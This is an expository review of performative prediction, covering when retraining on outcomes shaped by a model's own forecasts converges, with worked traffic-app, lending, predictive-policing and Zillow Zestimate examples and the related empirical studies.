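A working system can exceed the limit as it gains users. Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022) note in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* that the sensitivity of traffic to an app is roughly proportional to the size of its user base. If r is −2 times the share of drivers who use the app, copying the last outcome works when 40% of drivers use it (r = −0.8) and fails when 60% do (r = −1.2).

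### The general condition

Most models have many parameters, which Perdomo and colleagues write together as θ. Retraining chooses the parameters with the lowest average loss (the penalty for a wrong prediction, such as the squared error) on the data that the previous model produced. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model back, because no other model has a lower loss on that data.

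Whether retraining reaches such a model depends on three numbers:

- Sensitivity, ε: as before, the most that the data can move when the parameters move by one unit.
- Smoothness, β: the slope of the loss, with respect to the parameters, changes by at most β when either the parameters or the data move by one unit.
- Strong convexity, γ: plotted against the parameters, the loss is a bowl whose curvature is at least γ everywhere.

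If two models' parameters are one unit apart, the data they produce differ by at most ε, so the slopes of the loss differ by at most εβ. If the loss has curvature γ, this moves its minimum by at most εβ/γ. Retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. When ε < γ/β, this factor is below 1, so there is exactly one stable model and retraining approaches it from any starting point.

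The two-roads example is a special case. Let θ be the displayed share, y the outcome and (y − θ)² the loss. The slope with respect to θ is 2(θ − y), and it changes by 2 when either θ or y moves by one unit, so β is 2. The curvature is also 2, so γ is 2 and γ/β is 1. The average squared error is lowest when θ equals the average outcome, so retraining sets θ to that average. The outcome moves by |r| for each unit of θ, so ε is |r|, and the condition ε < γ/β becomes |r| < 1.

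The theorem also says how long to wait. The number of retrainings needed to get within a distance δ of the stable model is at most about:

log(starting distance / δ) / (1 − εβ/γ)

If r = −0.8 and the display starts 20 points from s, the formula gives 15 retrainings to bring it within one point of s, and the actual number is 14.

Perdomo and colleagues show that none of the three conditions can be dropped. In one counterexample, θ lies between −1 and 1, the loss is y times θ, and people's reaction makes y equal to εθ. If θ starts at 1, y is slightly positive, so the loss is lowest at θ = −1. Retraining moves θ there, which makes y slightly negative, so the next retraining moves θ back to 1. This repeats forever, however small ε is, because the loss is linear in θ and has no curvature to limit how far each retraining moves the model.

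The guarantee is weaker with finite samples. Retraining ends up near the stable model but not exactly at it, and the proof requires ε to be below γ/(2β). The required sample size also grows exponentially with the number of variables, so with ten variables, getting twice as close takes about a thousand times as much data.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner regard the theorem as an algorithmic counterpart to the 1954 results on correct public forecasts. The theorem does not assume that a perfect private forecast is possible. A stable model only has to be the best of the available models on the data it produces, and may still be poor.

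The model that retraining settles on may not have the lowest error. In the coin example with μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, retraining settles on a forecast of 64.3% heads, which matches how often the coin then lands heads. A forecast of 75% has a slightly lower average squared error on individual flips, 0.225 against 0.230, even though the coin then lands heads only 67.5% of the time. The higher forecast makes heads more likely, so each flip is easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest error on the data that its own predictions produce. The 75% forecast is optimal in this example, but it has a shift of 7.5 points, while the stable forecast has none.

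### Moving only part of the way

The overshooting at r = −1.2 has a simple remedy. Geiger and colleagues move the display only part of the way towards the last outcome:

next display = display + α(outcome − display)

The step α is 1 if the app copies the outcome and 0 if the display never changes. In the two-roads model, the outcome minus the display equals −(1 − r)(display − s). Substituting this gives:

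next display − s = [1 − α(1 − r)](display − s)

The bracket is zero when α = 1/(1 − r), so a step of this size moves the display to s in one round. For r = −1.2, α is about 0.45. The app moves from 70% towards 26%, stops at 50%, and is right from the second round onwards. Other step sizes also converge to s as long as α(1 − r) lies between 0 and 2. The next table gives the shift in points when r is −1.2.

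| Step α | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copying) | 44 | 52.8 | 63.4 |
| 0.75 | 44 | 28.6 | 18.6 |
| 0.45 (best) | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 44 | 34.3 | 26.8 |

For a self-fulfilling forecast, the best step is larger than 1, so copying the outcome moves the display too little. At r = +0.8 the best step is 5, because the outcome of 66% is only a fifth of the way from 70% to s, and the display has to move five times that far to reach s.

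The forecaster needs only a rough estimate of r. A forecaster who believes r is −0.8 when it is −1.2 will choose a step of 0.56, and the shift will still fall from 44 points to about 10 and then 2. But the forecaster still needs a way to get that estimate. Geiger and colleagues warn that fitting α to past data, as if forecasts had no influence, is only a first approximation, and that the forecaster should learn α from how people respond.

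In the noiseless example, two rounds are enough to calculate r. The display falls by 36 points, from 70% to 34%, and the outcome rises by 28.8 points, so r is −28.8/36 = −0.8. Real traffic also changes for reasons unrelated to the display. If roadworks elsewhere had raised s from 50% to 55% between the two rounds, the same calculation would give −1.05, and the forecaster would wrongly conclude that copying could never work.

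Damping also reduces the effect of chance variation on the forecast. Suppose the share on road A varies randomly with a standard deviation of 5 points around the value that the equation gives, and r is −0.8. Under copying, each day's random deviation enters the next display and drivers react to it, so the display varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 8.3 points. With a step of 1/(1 − r), or 0.56, this falls to 2.8 points. An even smaller step would reduce it further but follow real changes in s more slowly. Geiger and colleagues proved that 1/(1 − r) is the best step even if s drifts at random, but they assumed there is no other noise.

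Using older data has a similar effect. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) prove in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that retraining on a mix of data from several earlier rounds reaches a stable model in a broader class of problems than retraining on the last round alone, and can do so faster. In the two-roads model, showing the average of the last two outcomes makes the forecasts converge for any r between −2 and 1, whereas copying the last outcome does so only for r between −1 and 1. At r = −1.2, averaging makes the shift shrink over time, though unevenly, from 52.8 points in the second round to 5.3 in the third and back up to 28.5 in the fourth.

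### A trial in a campus cafeteria

Geiger and colleagues tried their damped update in a crowded campus cafeteria that served around 400 people a day. Every morning, a web app gave a new forecast of how long the queue would be at different times of day. Between 15 and 45 people used the app daily. The damped update ran for 35 days, and in a separate 35-day period the app showed the average of all past days instead. The mean squared error was 69.56 with the damped update and 74.25 with the average.

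That is an improvement of 6%, or 3% in the typical size of an error. Each method was used for only one period, so a change in menus, exams or weather could easily explain the gap. Switching between the methods every week or two would have spread such changes across both.

Even a reliable difference would provide little evidence about overshooting. App users made up between 4% and 11% of diners, so r was probably close to zero, although they may have told others about the forecast. A method that gives recent days more weight can beat a long-run average because demand for lunch changes over the term, even if nobody has seen the app.

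The comparison method was also a form of damping. Adding a day to an average of t days' outcomes moves the average a small part of the way towards the newest outcome, and this step shrinks as t grows. The trial therefore compared a fixed step with a shrinking one and did not test copying, the method that damping is meant to improve on. Geiger and colleagues also chose α from earlier observations rather than by varying the display to find r. The trial shows that the fixed-step method can run in a real cafeteria without making forecasts obviously worse.

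### When reactions are sudden or slow

Under Perdomo and colleagues' condition, a tiny change in the model must not cause a large change in the data. Schools that help every student below a cutoff violate this condition. In the earlier example, 55% of students graduate without help and 70% with it. If the cutoff is 60% and the first forecast is 55%, counsellors help the students, 70% graduate, and the retrained model predicts 70%. The next year's students then get no help, 55% graduate, and the forecast returns to 55%, so the cycle repeats with an error of 15 percentage points every year.

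Retraining on the average of all years so far works better. The forecast approaches the cutoff, with values of 58.8%, 61%, 60% and 59.3% in years 5 to 8. In the long run, students get help about one year in three. The randomised forecasts earlier produced the same mixture, but here the school reached it without knowing how students respond.

Farina and Perdomo (2026) prove a general version of this in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*. Their result applies to any learning algorithm whose average regret shrinks towards zero. If the algorithm runs for T rounds and one of its T models is then picked at random for each use, the resulting mixture is stable to within the average regret. This means that no single model would have done better by more than that amount on the data the mixture produces. The amount shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T for squared error,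 and to 1/√T for convex losses in general. Retraining on all past data meets the regret condition for squared error, and so does gradient descent, which adjusts a model in small steps.

The proof makes no assumption about how people respond. Perdomo's earlier method also allowed jumps, but only when predictions influence outcomes. The new result also covers predictions that change people's characteristics, as when loan applicants rearrange their finances to get a better score. However, it establishes a weaker kind of stability, in which the school's forecasts are right on average over the years even though no single year's forecast is right.

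Randomising also avoids a computational problem. According to *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026), finding a single stable model is PPAD-complete when people react too strongly to meet Perdomo and colleagues' condition. Like finding a Nash equilibrium, this has no known method that is fast in general. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) had earlier relaxed the theory in a different way, by letting the data depend on a model's predictions rather than directly on its parameters. That suits neural networks, since two networks can have very different parameters and give nearly the same predictions.

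The basic theory needs a different extension when people react slowly. As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, it assumes that people respond to each model as if it were the first. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (2020) extends the convergence results to populations whose response also depends on their previous state. Farina and Perdomo allow the response to depend on the entire history of models.

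It can help if traffic responds slowly to the display. Suppose r is −1.2, but each morning's outcome is halfway between the previous day's outcome and the value the display would otherwise produce. Traffic starts at an even split, and the app copies each outcome.

| Display | Outcome | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 38% | 32 |
| 38% | 51.2% | 13.2 |
| 51.2% | 49.9% | 1.3 |

Copying failed at this value of r when everyone reacted at once. Here the drivers' inertia has the same effect as a damped update with a step of one half. A company's errors may therefore shrink because its users react slowly, and the same retraining schedule could become unstable if they reacted faster.

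Traffic also changes for reasons unrelated to the app. Lee and Zrnic (2026) combine both kinds of change in *Partially Performative Prediction* and work out when retraining can keep up. In the two-roads model with copying, suppose s rises by one point per round because of new housing near road A. For any r with |r| below 1, the shift settles at one point rather than zero, because the display is always one round behind.

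The theory has also been applied to other settings recently. *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues, 2025) applies it to several learning agents at once. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) applies it to language models, connecting stability to repeated training on generated text, which can make the models' output lose variety or degenerate in other ways.

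### Outcomes the model never sees

So far, the forecaster has learned how every case turned out. A bank does not. It finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, so its data contain partial labels, the model-side counterpart of bandit feedback. (A label is the recorded outcome of a case.)

Suppose a bank lends to anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is at least 80%. In each of two groups of applicants, A and B, 90% would repay, but the bank's first model underestimates group B's repayment rate.

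| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 90% | 90% |
| Model's estimate | 90% | 70% |
| Bank's decision | lend | refuse |
| Repayment on record | 90% | none |
| Estimate after retraining | 90% | 70% |

The bank can retrain every month for ten years without correcting the 20-point error. Its records will show no errors, because it can check only its forecasts for group A. If the model had instead overrated a group, predicting that 95% would repay when only 70% would, the bank would have lent to them, lost money and corrected the estimate. The errors that persist are those that lead the bank to refuse loans, just as drivers keep avoiding a road after one bad trip.

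The bank could find the error by lending to a few refused applicants chosen at random. Out of 20 such loans in group B, it should expect about 18 to be repaid, not 14. But it would have to make loans that it would normally refuse based on its model's predictions.

This problem differs from people reacting to predictions, because the bank's refusals do not change anyone's ability to repay. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish a loop in which only approved loans enter the data from one in which a high interest rate makes default more likely, and the same bank can have both.

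Policing provided an influential early example. Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated PredPol, a commercial system that decides where to send patrols, on drug crime in Oakland, California, and found that it kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) tried to explain why in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*.

An urn with balls of two colours, one for each area, can represent the police records. Each day, a ball drawn at random decides where the single patrol goes. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn, so the area is more likely to be drawn again. When both areas have the same crime rate, the urn settles on a random mix instead of an even split, and that mix depends on which balls the urn contained at the start.

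Even a slight difference in crime rates eventually sends nearly all patrols to the area with the higher rate. If an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to area A and 11% of visits to area B, the share of patrols going to B is certain to approach 100%. In a simpler version, patrols start evenly split and are then divided in proportion to the crimes discovered in the previous period. The ratio of B's patrols to A's grows by a factor of 11/10 each period, because the crimes discovered in B reflect both its slightly higher crime rate and the extra patrols it already has. B has 72% of the patrols after 10 periods and 99% after 50, whereas a split in proportion to crime would give it 52%.

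Ensign and colleagues then simulated 1,000 days in the two areas of Oakland with the most recorded drug incidents. Estimated drug use would justify sending 56.7% of patrols to the first area, but the urn model moved towards sending all of them there. Including crimes reported by residents, which reach the police wherever the patrols are, reduced this excess but didn't eliminate it. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, their formula gives the first area about 60% of patrols.

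"Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing" proposes discarding a larger share of crime records from areas that are patrolled more. If patrols go to area A 90% of the time and to area B 10% of the time, the police drop 90% of the crimes they discover in A and 10% of those in B before retraining. If the two areas have equal crime rates, each then contributes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 times that rate to the data, so the extra patrols in A no longer count as extra crime. In the paper's urn model, where the mix of balls represents the predicted share of crime in each area, this change moved the mix to the correct share. In simulations of PredPol itself, the forecasts still varied a great deal, but around the correct share.

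The correction relies on the generous assumption that discovered and reported crimes both reflect the true crime rate. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that real crime reports vary by area and type, and that the correction might then fail. The correction also needs at least occasional patrols everywhere. Their model sends patrols by chance, so a neglected area still gets occasional visits, whereas a bank with a fixed cutoff never lends to group B.

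Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) study fixed cutoffs in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*. They first prove how badly retraining can go wrong even when nobody reacts to the model. In their example, every applicant would repay, and a single feature, x, is −1 for 90% of applicants and +1 for the rest. The model has one parameter, θ, between 0 and some maximum. A larger θ raises the estimates for applicants with x = +1 and lowers them for those with x = −1.

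With complete data, the best value of θ is 0, which treats everyone alike. But if θ starts even slightly above 0, the bank accepts only applicants with x = +1. They all repay, so retraining pushes θ to its maximum, as far from the best value as the model allows. If the maximum is 3, the model predicts a 5% chance of repayment for nine-tenths of applicants, although all of them would repay.

In their solution, the bank uses each refused applicant's application to set a lower and an upper limit on that person's chance of repaying. It then trains the model against an approximate worst case within those limits. The possible error from one retraining is proportional to the share of applicants refused times the average gap between the limits. If the bank refuses half of its applicants and knows nothing about them, the limits are 0% and 100%, and the product is 0.5. If it narrows each gap to 20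 percentage points, the product falls to 0.1. Data on people whom earlier models accepted can help narrow the gaps, provided that the chance of repaying does not change too much from one model to the next.

In lending simulations, the method performed nearly as well as retraining with complete data. It keeps the model within a limited distance of the stable model but does not guarantee that retraining will converge. The method also depends on the limits being correct, which may be hard for a bank to check if it has never lent to a group.

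### More than a score, less than the full picture

Even a forecaster who sees every outcome sees them under only one model at a time. Jagadeesan and colleagues explain that this forecaster still learns more than a gambler in a bandit problem, who chooses among slot machines and sees only the payout of the one played. After using a model, the forecaster receives the data and can calculate how any other model would have scored on the same data. They must guess only how the data would have changed if people had seen the other model's predictions.

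On the morning the app showed 70%, the outcome was 34%. Suppose the company knows that r lies between −0.8 and 0.8, so moving the display by one point moves the outcome by at most 0.8 points.

| Display | Outcome it could have produced | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (shown) | 34% | 36 points |
| 40% | 10% to 58% | 0 to 30 points |
| 90% | 18% to 50% | 40 to 72 points |

The company can tell that 40% would have been better than the 70% it showed, and that 90% would have been worse, without showing drivers either forecast. A standard bandit algorithm would use only the score, an error of 36 points at 70%. It would have to assume that the error could change by up to 1.8 points for each point of change in the forecast, because the forecast and the outcome can both move. The error at 90% could then be anything from 0 to 72 points, and the algorithm might have to show drivers that forecast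 to find out.

Jagadeesan and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm that discards bad models without trying them. Its regret, measured against the performatively optimal model, grows at most at about this rate over T rounds:

√T + T^((d+1)/(d+2)) × (Lε)^(d/(d+2))

Here L is how fast the loss changes with the data, and d measures how many different models are nearly as good as the best one. The second term comes from having to learn how people react. It disappears when ε is 0, since a single round of data is then enough to compare all models, apart from sampling error. An ordinary bandit algorithm would still have to try many of them. However, the new algorithm needs a value for ε in advance, and a value that is too low could make it discard the best model.

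Partial labels remove much of this advantage. The company can score any display because it knows how many drivers took each road, but a bank that rejected group B has no repayments from that group to score a model that would have accepted it.

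## Do errors fade or build up outside the laboratory?

If a website values a house at $500,000 and the house then sells for that price, the website may have estimated the market price correctly, or the seller and buyer may have used its estimate to decide what to ask and offer. A model's accuracy therefore does not show whether it only predicted an outcome or also helped to cause it.

The US property website Zillow publishes a price estimate, called the Zestimate, for 104 million homes. In March 2022 it reported a median error of 1.9% for homes on the market and 6.9% for homes off the market. Fu, Jin and Liu (2023) explain in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?* that the Zestimate uses the seller's asking price once a home is listed. The lower error therefore partly reflects asking prices, which sellers may have set after looking at an earlier Zestimate.

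### Adding noise to find the feedback

Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, add small random errors to a model's predictions to distinguish how well it foresees outcomes from how much it influences them. In their example, a search engine has learned that news pages get many clicks. It displays pages that it predicts are news more prominently, the prominence brings them more clicks, and the model then rates them as even more newsworthy. A strong correlation between today's and tomorrow's predictions would not prove that this feedback is happening, because the same pages may be popular on both days anyway. Switching the model off would be a better test, but other software may depend on it.

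The method has four steps:

1. Compute today's prediction for each case, add a small random number and publish the result.
2. Use the data to estimate what tomorrow's prediction usually is for a case with that original prediction.
3. Subtract this estimate from tomorrow's actual prediction.
4. Check whether the remainder varies with the random number.

The random number is unrelated to anything else about the case, so it can affect tomorrow's prediction only if someone or something reacted to the published figure. If the effect follows a straight line, its strength is:

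feedback = covariance(tomorrow's prediction, noise) / variance(noise)

We can find the response coefficient r the same way, using outcomes instead of tomorrow's predictions. Suppose a property website adds $5,000 to half of its estimates, chosen at random, and subtracts $5,000 from the rest. If the first group sells for $1,500 more on average, r is 1,500/10,000 = 0.15. Unlike the roadworks in the traffic example, a change in mortgage rates would not spoil this calculation, because it would affect both groups equally.

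Estimating r takes a lot of data even when there is little noise. If other factors make sale prices vary with a standard deviation of $40,000, then 25,600 sales would narrow r only to between about 0.05 and 0.25. Halving the width of that range would take four times as many sales. Steps 2 and 3 help by removing the variation that today's prediction already explains.

A traffic app has a harder task because all its users share the same roads, so it gets only one outcome per day. If it varied its forecast with a standard deviation of 2 points, and traffic varied by 5 points for other reasons, five months of data would give r only to within about 0.4.

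The method compares cases with each other, so it misses any boost that publication gives to all of them equally. It also misses part of the effect when a high sale price for one home raises the estimates for its neighbours, because the rise reaches neighbours in both groups. Wager and colleagues tried the method on a search-engine model by inserting artificial feedback into historical records. Their pilot tested the method but did not measure feedback in the live search engine.

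### How Zestimates moved prices

Zillow created something close to this experiment by accident when it updated its algorithm in April, June and October 2019. Each update suddenly changed the Zestimates of most homes, by amounts that depended on the homes' features. If an update raises the estimates for homes with garages, and sellers of those homes start asking for more at that moment while other sellers do not, the Zestimate is the likely cause. Fu and colleagues used the updates in this way. They had to assume that people did not change how much they valued garages, or any other feature, at the same time.

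They recorded the Zillow pages of about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh roughly every two weeks from March 2019 to March 2021. This captured the Zestimates that people saw at the time, whereas the history graph on Zillow's website shows what the current algorithm would have estimated in the past. Their main sample contains 38,491 homes that went on the market.

A 1% higher Zestimate before listing raised the asking price by 0.73%. Among homes listed within about a month of an update, the effect was 0.58%. After listing, a 1% higher Zestimate raised the sale price by 0.08% for a given asking price.

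The sale-price result is much less certain. It comes from 1,059 sales in Boston and Pittsburgh, because Texas does not require sellers to disclose sale prices. Its 95% interval runs from almost zero to 0.16%. Without the June update, the estimate falls to 0.05% and is no longer statistically significant. In the main analysis, Zestimates had no clear effect on whether or how quickly a home sold.

The Zestimate, in turn, adjusted quickly to the asking price. Fu and colleagues compared homes whose pages they had recorded one day before listing with homes recorded one day after, and the Zestimate followed the asking price more closely in the second group. It also moved closer to the sale price as the sale went through.

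### Why errors fade in the simulation

Zestimates influence prices, and prices influence later Zestimates. To see whether errors would persist in this loop, Fu and colleagues simulated 10,000 similar homes that would each sell for 100 without a Zestimate. In week 21 they raised every estimate, by 20% on average. Asking prices jumped by about 15% and sale prices by much less, and both were back to normal after about 60 weeks. When they raised one week's sale prices instead, the effect faded in about 20 weeks.

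In the simulation, the Zestimate of an unlisted home is the average of the previous week's asking and sale prices. If only new asking prices counted, each pass through the loop would leave 73% of an error, so less than 5% would remain after ten. Sale prices react less, so including them makes the error fade faster. The simulation is an example of the self-fulfilling case with r between 0 and 1, in which retraining on the latest outcomes converges. Averaging also lets overestimates of some homes cancel out underestimates of others. Zillow seems to hide some Zestimates that are far from the asking price, and adding this rule to the simulation made errors fade faster.

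The simulation probably makes errors fade too quickly, because its sale price depends on the Zestimate but not on the asking price, and a seller who asks for more may well get more. In the data, a 1% higher asking price went with a 0.94% higher sale price. Part of that link exists because better homes have higher asking prices, and the study does not separate this from the effect of the asking price itself. If the whole link were causal, a Zestimate that was 10% too high would raise the sale price by about 8%, not 1%. Errors would still fade, but about a tenth of the original error could remain after ten passes.

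Fu and colleagues also looked at whether errors faded in real prices after the United States declared a national emergency over COVID-19 in March 2020. Homes already on the market had asking prices from before the declaration. In some postcode areas, these homes then sold for more, relative to their asking prices, than earlier sales and local conditions would predict. In others they sold for less. For homes listed later, the table shows the approximate percentage by which prices were higher in the first kind of area.

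| Listed in 2020 | Gap in asking prices | Gap in sale prices |
|---|---|---|
| March–April | 1.6% | −1.5% |
| May–June | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| July–August | 4.9% | 2.7% |
| September–October | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| November–December | 2.3% | −2.7% |

Only the two gaps for May–June and the asking-price gap for July–August are statistically significant. The pattern fits a disturbance that spreads and then fades within months, but the later estimates are too imprecise to rule out a lasting gap of several percent in asking prices. There was no comparable market without Zestimates, so the data cannot show whether the loop made the disturbance last longer.

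### When the algorithm becomes overconfident

The simulation keeps people's responses fixed. In *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (Malik and Manzoor, 2023), people rely more on an estimate when it appears more accurate. Mistakes about individual homes fade in this model too, but people's reliance on the estimates can build up. The mistakes don't cause a general price bubble, because some estimates are too high and others too low.

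Buyers and sellers in the model combine their own valuation with the website's estimate:

valuation = (1 − α) × own valuation + α × website's estimate

Here α is their reliance on the website. It plays the same role as r, because raising the estimate by a dollar raises the expected sale price by α dollars. The website cannot observe a home's true value, so it measures its error against the sale price. As reliance grows, sale prices move towards the estimates and the measured error shrinks:

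measured error ≈ (1 − α) × error measured before publication

People then decide how much to rely on the website by comparing this figure with the typical error in their own valuations:

α = (own error)² / [(own error)² + (measured error)²]

Suppose people are typically wrong by $10,000 about homes worth $1 million. The table shows two websites that Malik and Manzoor use as examples, one with a measured error of $20,000 before publication and the other with $14,100.

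| Round | Reliance, first website | Measured error | Reliance, second website | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before publication | 0% | $20,000 | 0% | $14,100 |
| 1 | 20% | $16,000 | 33% | $9,400 |
| 2 | 28% | $14,400 | 53% | $6,700 |
| 3 | 33% | $13,500 | 69% | $4,300 |
| 4 | 35% | $12,900 | 84% | $2,200 |
| Long run | 50% | $10,000 | 100% | $0 |

The second website eventually reports perfect accuracy, because every home sells for the price the website shows. Its estimates are still about $13,500 away from the homes' true values. The displayed predictions match the outcomes, so there is no shift, but the sale prices now contain the website's errors.

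Full reliance is the only possible end point if the website's initial measured error is less than twice people's own error. An algorithm that is much less accurate than its users can therefore end up setting every price. Improving the algorithm makes full reliance more likely, because people rely more on a more accurate website from the start.

Without the website, sale prices in this example would typically be about $4,100 from the true value, because buyers and sellers make different mistakes and many of these cancel out when they bargain. Bargaining cannot remove a mistake that both sides took from the same website, so when both rely on it fully, sale prices are off by the full $13,500. Relying on the website also helps people agree on a price. In the model, this raises the average seller's payoff when staying on the market is costly, but it can also make each seller's payoff less certain,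 so sellers who dislike risk may be worse off.

Reliance builds up like this only if people take the published accuracy at face value and the website does not correct it. Malik and Manzoor found some evidence that reliance responds to apparent accuracy, as reliance varied with the width of the price range Zillow displays around each Zestimate. Yu (2020), in *Algorithmic Outputs as Information Source*, found that people relied more on Zestimates when their private information made it harder to agree on a price.

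But actual reliance seems far below 100%. Malik and Manzoor used Zillow's algorithm updates to estimate it at 15% on average. That also makes it unlikely that a 10% error in the Zestimate raises sale prices by close to 8%. Malik and Manzoor found that when a home sold for $10,000 more, the Zestimates of about 25 similar homes rose by at least $2,000. At 15% reliance, each of those homes would sell for about $300 more, or 3% of the original $10,000.

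Zillow may also have corrected some overconfidence itself. After a major update in June 2021, the average width of its displayed price ranges rose from 22.7% to 24.7%, even though the average error fell from 4.4% to 3.4%. Malik and Manzoor suggest that the earlier ranges had been too narrow, but they do not treat the change as confirming their model.

In the model, a website that knows how much its users rely on its estimates can easily correct the measured error. At 15% reliance, it would divide the error by 0.85, which turns $17,000 back into $20,000. Measuring reliance is harder. *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* considers hiding some estimates at random, but buyers might think a missing estimate means something is wrong with the home. Adding small errors on purpose would avoid this problem, but a website that deliberately published wrong house values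 would probably face close scrutiny.

### Can errors in both directions push prices up?

In Fu and colleagues' simulation, overestimates and underestimates can cancel out. Silaghi, Alssadi and colleagues (2024) object in *Modeling the Feedback of AI Price Estimations on Actual Market Values* that both kinds of error can raise prices when sellers have more bargaining power than buyers.

Suppose a website values a $400,000 house at $380,000. The owner and the bidders who visit know that this is too low, so the house sells for $400,000. The algorithm treats its valuation of the building as correct, so it attributes the extra $20,000 to a rise in the location's value and raises its estimates for nearby homes.

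Now suppose the website values the same house at $420,000. The owner asks for that much, and a buyer who trusts the website pays it. The sale price matches the valuation, so the algorithm records no error. But the neighbours know that the house was worth less, so they conclude that the market has risen and ask for more when they sell their own homes. In both cases, prices can rise again each time the house changes hands, because the algorithm never corrects its valuation of the building.

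Silaghi and colleagues simulated a city of about a million homes and found that prices rose in proportion to the size of the errors in the website's estimates. This follows largely from their assumption that every home sells for the higher of the website's estimate and the owner's valuation. They also assume a permanent seller's market. Prices could still rise under a weaker version of this pricing rule, as long as sellers reject low estimates more often than buyers reject high ones.

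The Pittsburgh data do not suggest that Zestimates set a minimum price. Fu and colleagues report that Zestimates there averaged $249,000 shortly after listing, while sale prices averaged $235,000. The two averages cover slightly different sets of homes, but the average sale price was also below the average Zestimate in Boston.

Silaghi and colleagues make the stronger point that the COVID-19 disturbance came from outside the loop, so its fading does not show what happens to errors that the algorithm keeps making. They propose publishing estimates only for homes whose owners agree. In their model, this could prevent at most about half of the price rise, because neighbours would no longer react to overestimates but the algorithm would still misread sales above its estimates.

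### Who gains from the estimates?

An estimate can influence prices and still help the people who use it. *Unequal Impact of Zestimate on the Housing Market* (2025), which shares its first author, Runshan Fu, with the feedback study, compares sales in Pittsburgh with a modelled market without Zestimates and finds that both buyers and sellers benefit from the estimates on average. Zestimates make sellers less uncertain about what their home is worth, so they are more willing to wait for a buyer who values it highly.

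The study covers 4,027 homes listed in 140 neighbourhoods between February and October 2019. According to INFORMS's *New Research Finds Zillow’s Zestimate Reduces Uncertainty and Improves Outcomes* (2025), a release from the study's publisher, Zestimates raised seller profit by 4.36% and buyer surplus by 5.94%. Buyer surplus is the difference between the most a buyer would have paid and the actual price. Rotman Insights Hub's *How AI is making housing markets fairer* breaks the gains down by neighbourhood:

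| Neighbourhood's Zestimate | Rise in buyer surplus | Rise in seller profit |
|---|---|---|
| Below $130,000 | 9.09% | 4.78% |
| $131,000 to $279,000 | 3.26% | 4.19% |
| Above $280,000 | 7.26% | 4.21% |

Miller's *Machine Learning Algorithm That Prices Properties’ Value Benefitted Market* gives slightly lower figures for the same study, 5.4% for buyers and 4.2% for sellers overall, but the poorest neighbourhoods again gain the most. Zestimates are less accurate there, yet they help more because people have less other information. These gains are percentages, so rich neighbourhoods may still gain more in dollars.

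The results do not settle whether errors build up. As Miller reports, the model assumes that Zestimates are right on average, which rules out the one-sided errors that Silaghi and colleagues describe. The model also leaves out bidding wars and assumes that buyers consider one home at a time. Nine months of listings is too short a period to show whether people would come to rely more on Zestimates over the years.

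Some people were also worse off, despite the average gains. INFORMS reports that buyer surplus rose for 73% of the homes that Zillow overvalued, but seller profit rose for only 44% of those it undervalued.

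## How does the shift affect trust and reliance?

Trust here means a person's belief about how accurate or helpful the predictions are, and reliance means how far the person's decisions depend on them. In Malik and Manzoor's housing model, people rely more on an estimate when it looks more accurate. Zhang and colleagues argue similarly that when the shift in the taxi game gets smaller, the display looks more accurate in hindsight, so people will trust and rely on it more.

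The taxi game measured neither, so Zhang and colleagues suggest a follow-up that charges players to see the display and compares what they will pay with what it is worth to them. Until someone runs that study, the evidence for the argument has to come from other experiments, and in most of them the advice could not change the outcome.

### Do people notice that the shift has changed?

Players in the taxi game could not have noticed the shift, because none of them saw the outcome the researchers used to calculate it. With full feedback, the same display looked nearly right to level-1 players and badly wrong to level-2 players. If trust depends on the errors people see, the two groups would have come to trust the display to very different degrees, however the shift changed.

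A real traffic app could report its errors to everyone, but drivers would still struggle to see a gradual improvement. Suppose an app's average error falls steadily from 30 points to 20 over 15 days, while the daily error varies by about 10 points for other reasons. A driver who compares the first five days with the last five should find an improvement of about 7 points, but chance alone often produces a difference of 6.

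People's impressions can also change for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), people who gave a system corrective feedback thought it was less accurate than people who gave none did, regardless of how its accuracy changed.

### Can a display be wrong and still worth using?

Zhang and colleagues also argue that a large shift need not drive users away, because a display that is consistently wrong but shows its errors may be more useful than one with hidden errors.

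Suppose one traffic app always overstates the share of drivers on road A by 20 percentage points. Another is off by only 10 points, but is too high on half of the days and too low on the other half, with no pattern. The second app has the smaller shift, but drivers who see an app's errors every evening can learn to correct for them only if they use the first app.

The taxi game supports part of this argument, since level-2 players guessed the crowd's choices better when they saw the display's errors. They may have had little trust in the display's accuracy but still relied on it in every round to work out where everyone else would go.

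### Predictions that came true because people changed

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) measured what people believed about an AI's accuracy while that accuracy was rising. It used a version of Newcomb's paradox, a thought experiment from decision theory. Box A always contains $1. Box B contains $3 if an AI has predicted that the participant will take only box B, and nothing if it has predicted that they will take both. The contents are fixed before the participant chooses, and they see the prediction only afterwards.

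Taking both boxes always pays a dollar more than taking box B alone. But people may feel that whatever they choose, the AI will have foreseen it. If they believe it is right with probability p, they expect these payoffs:

- only box B: 3p
- both boxes: 1 + 3(1 − p)

By this reasoning, leaving the dollar behind is better when p is above two-thirds.

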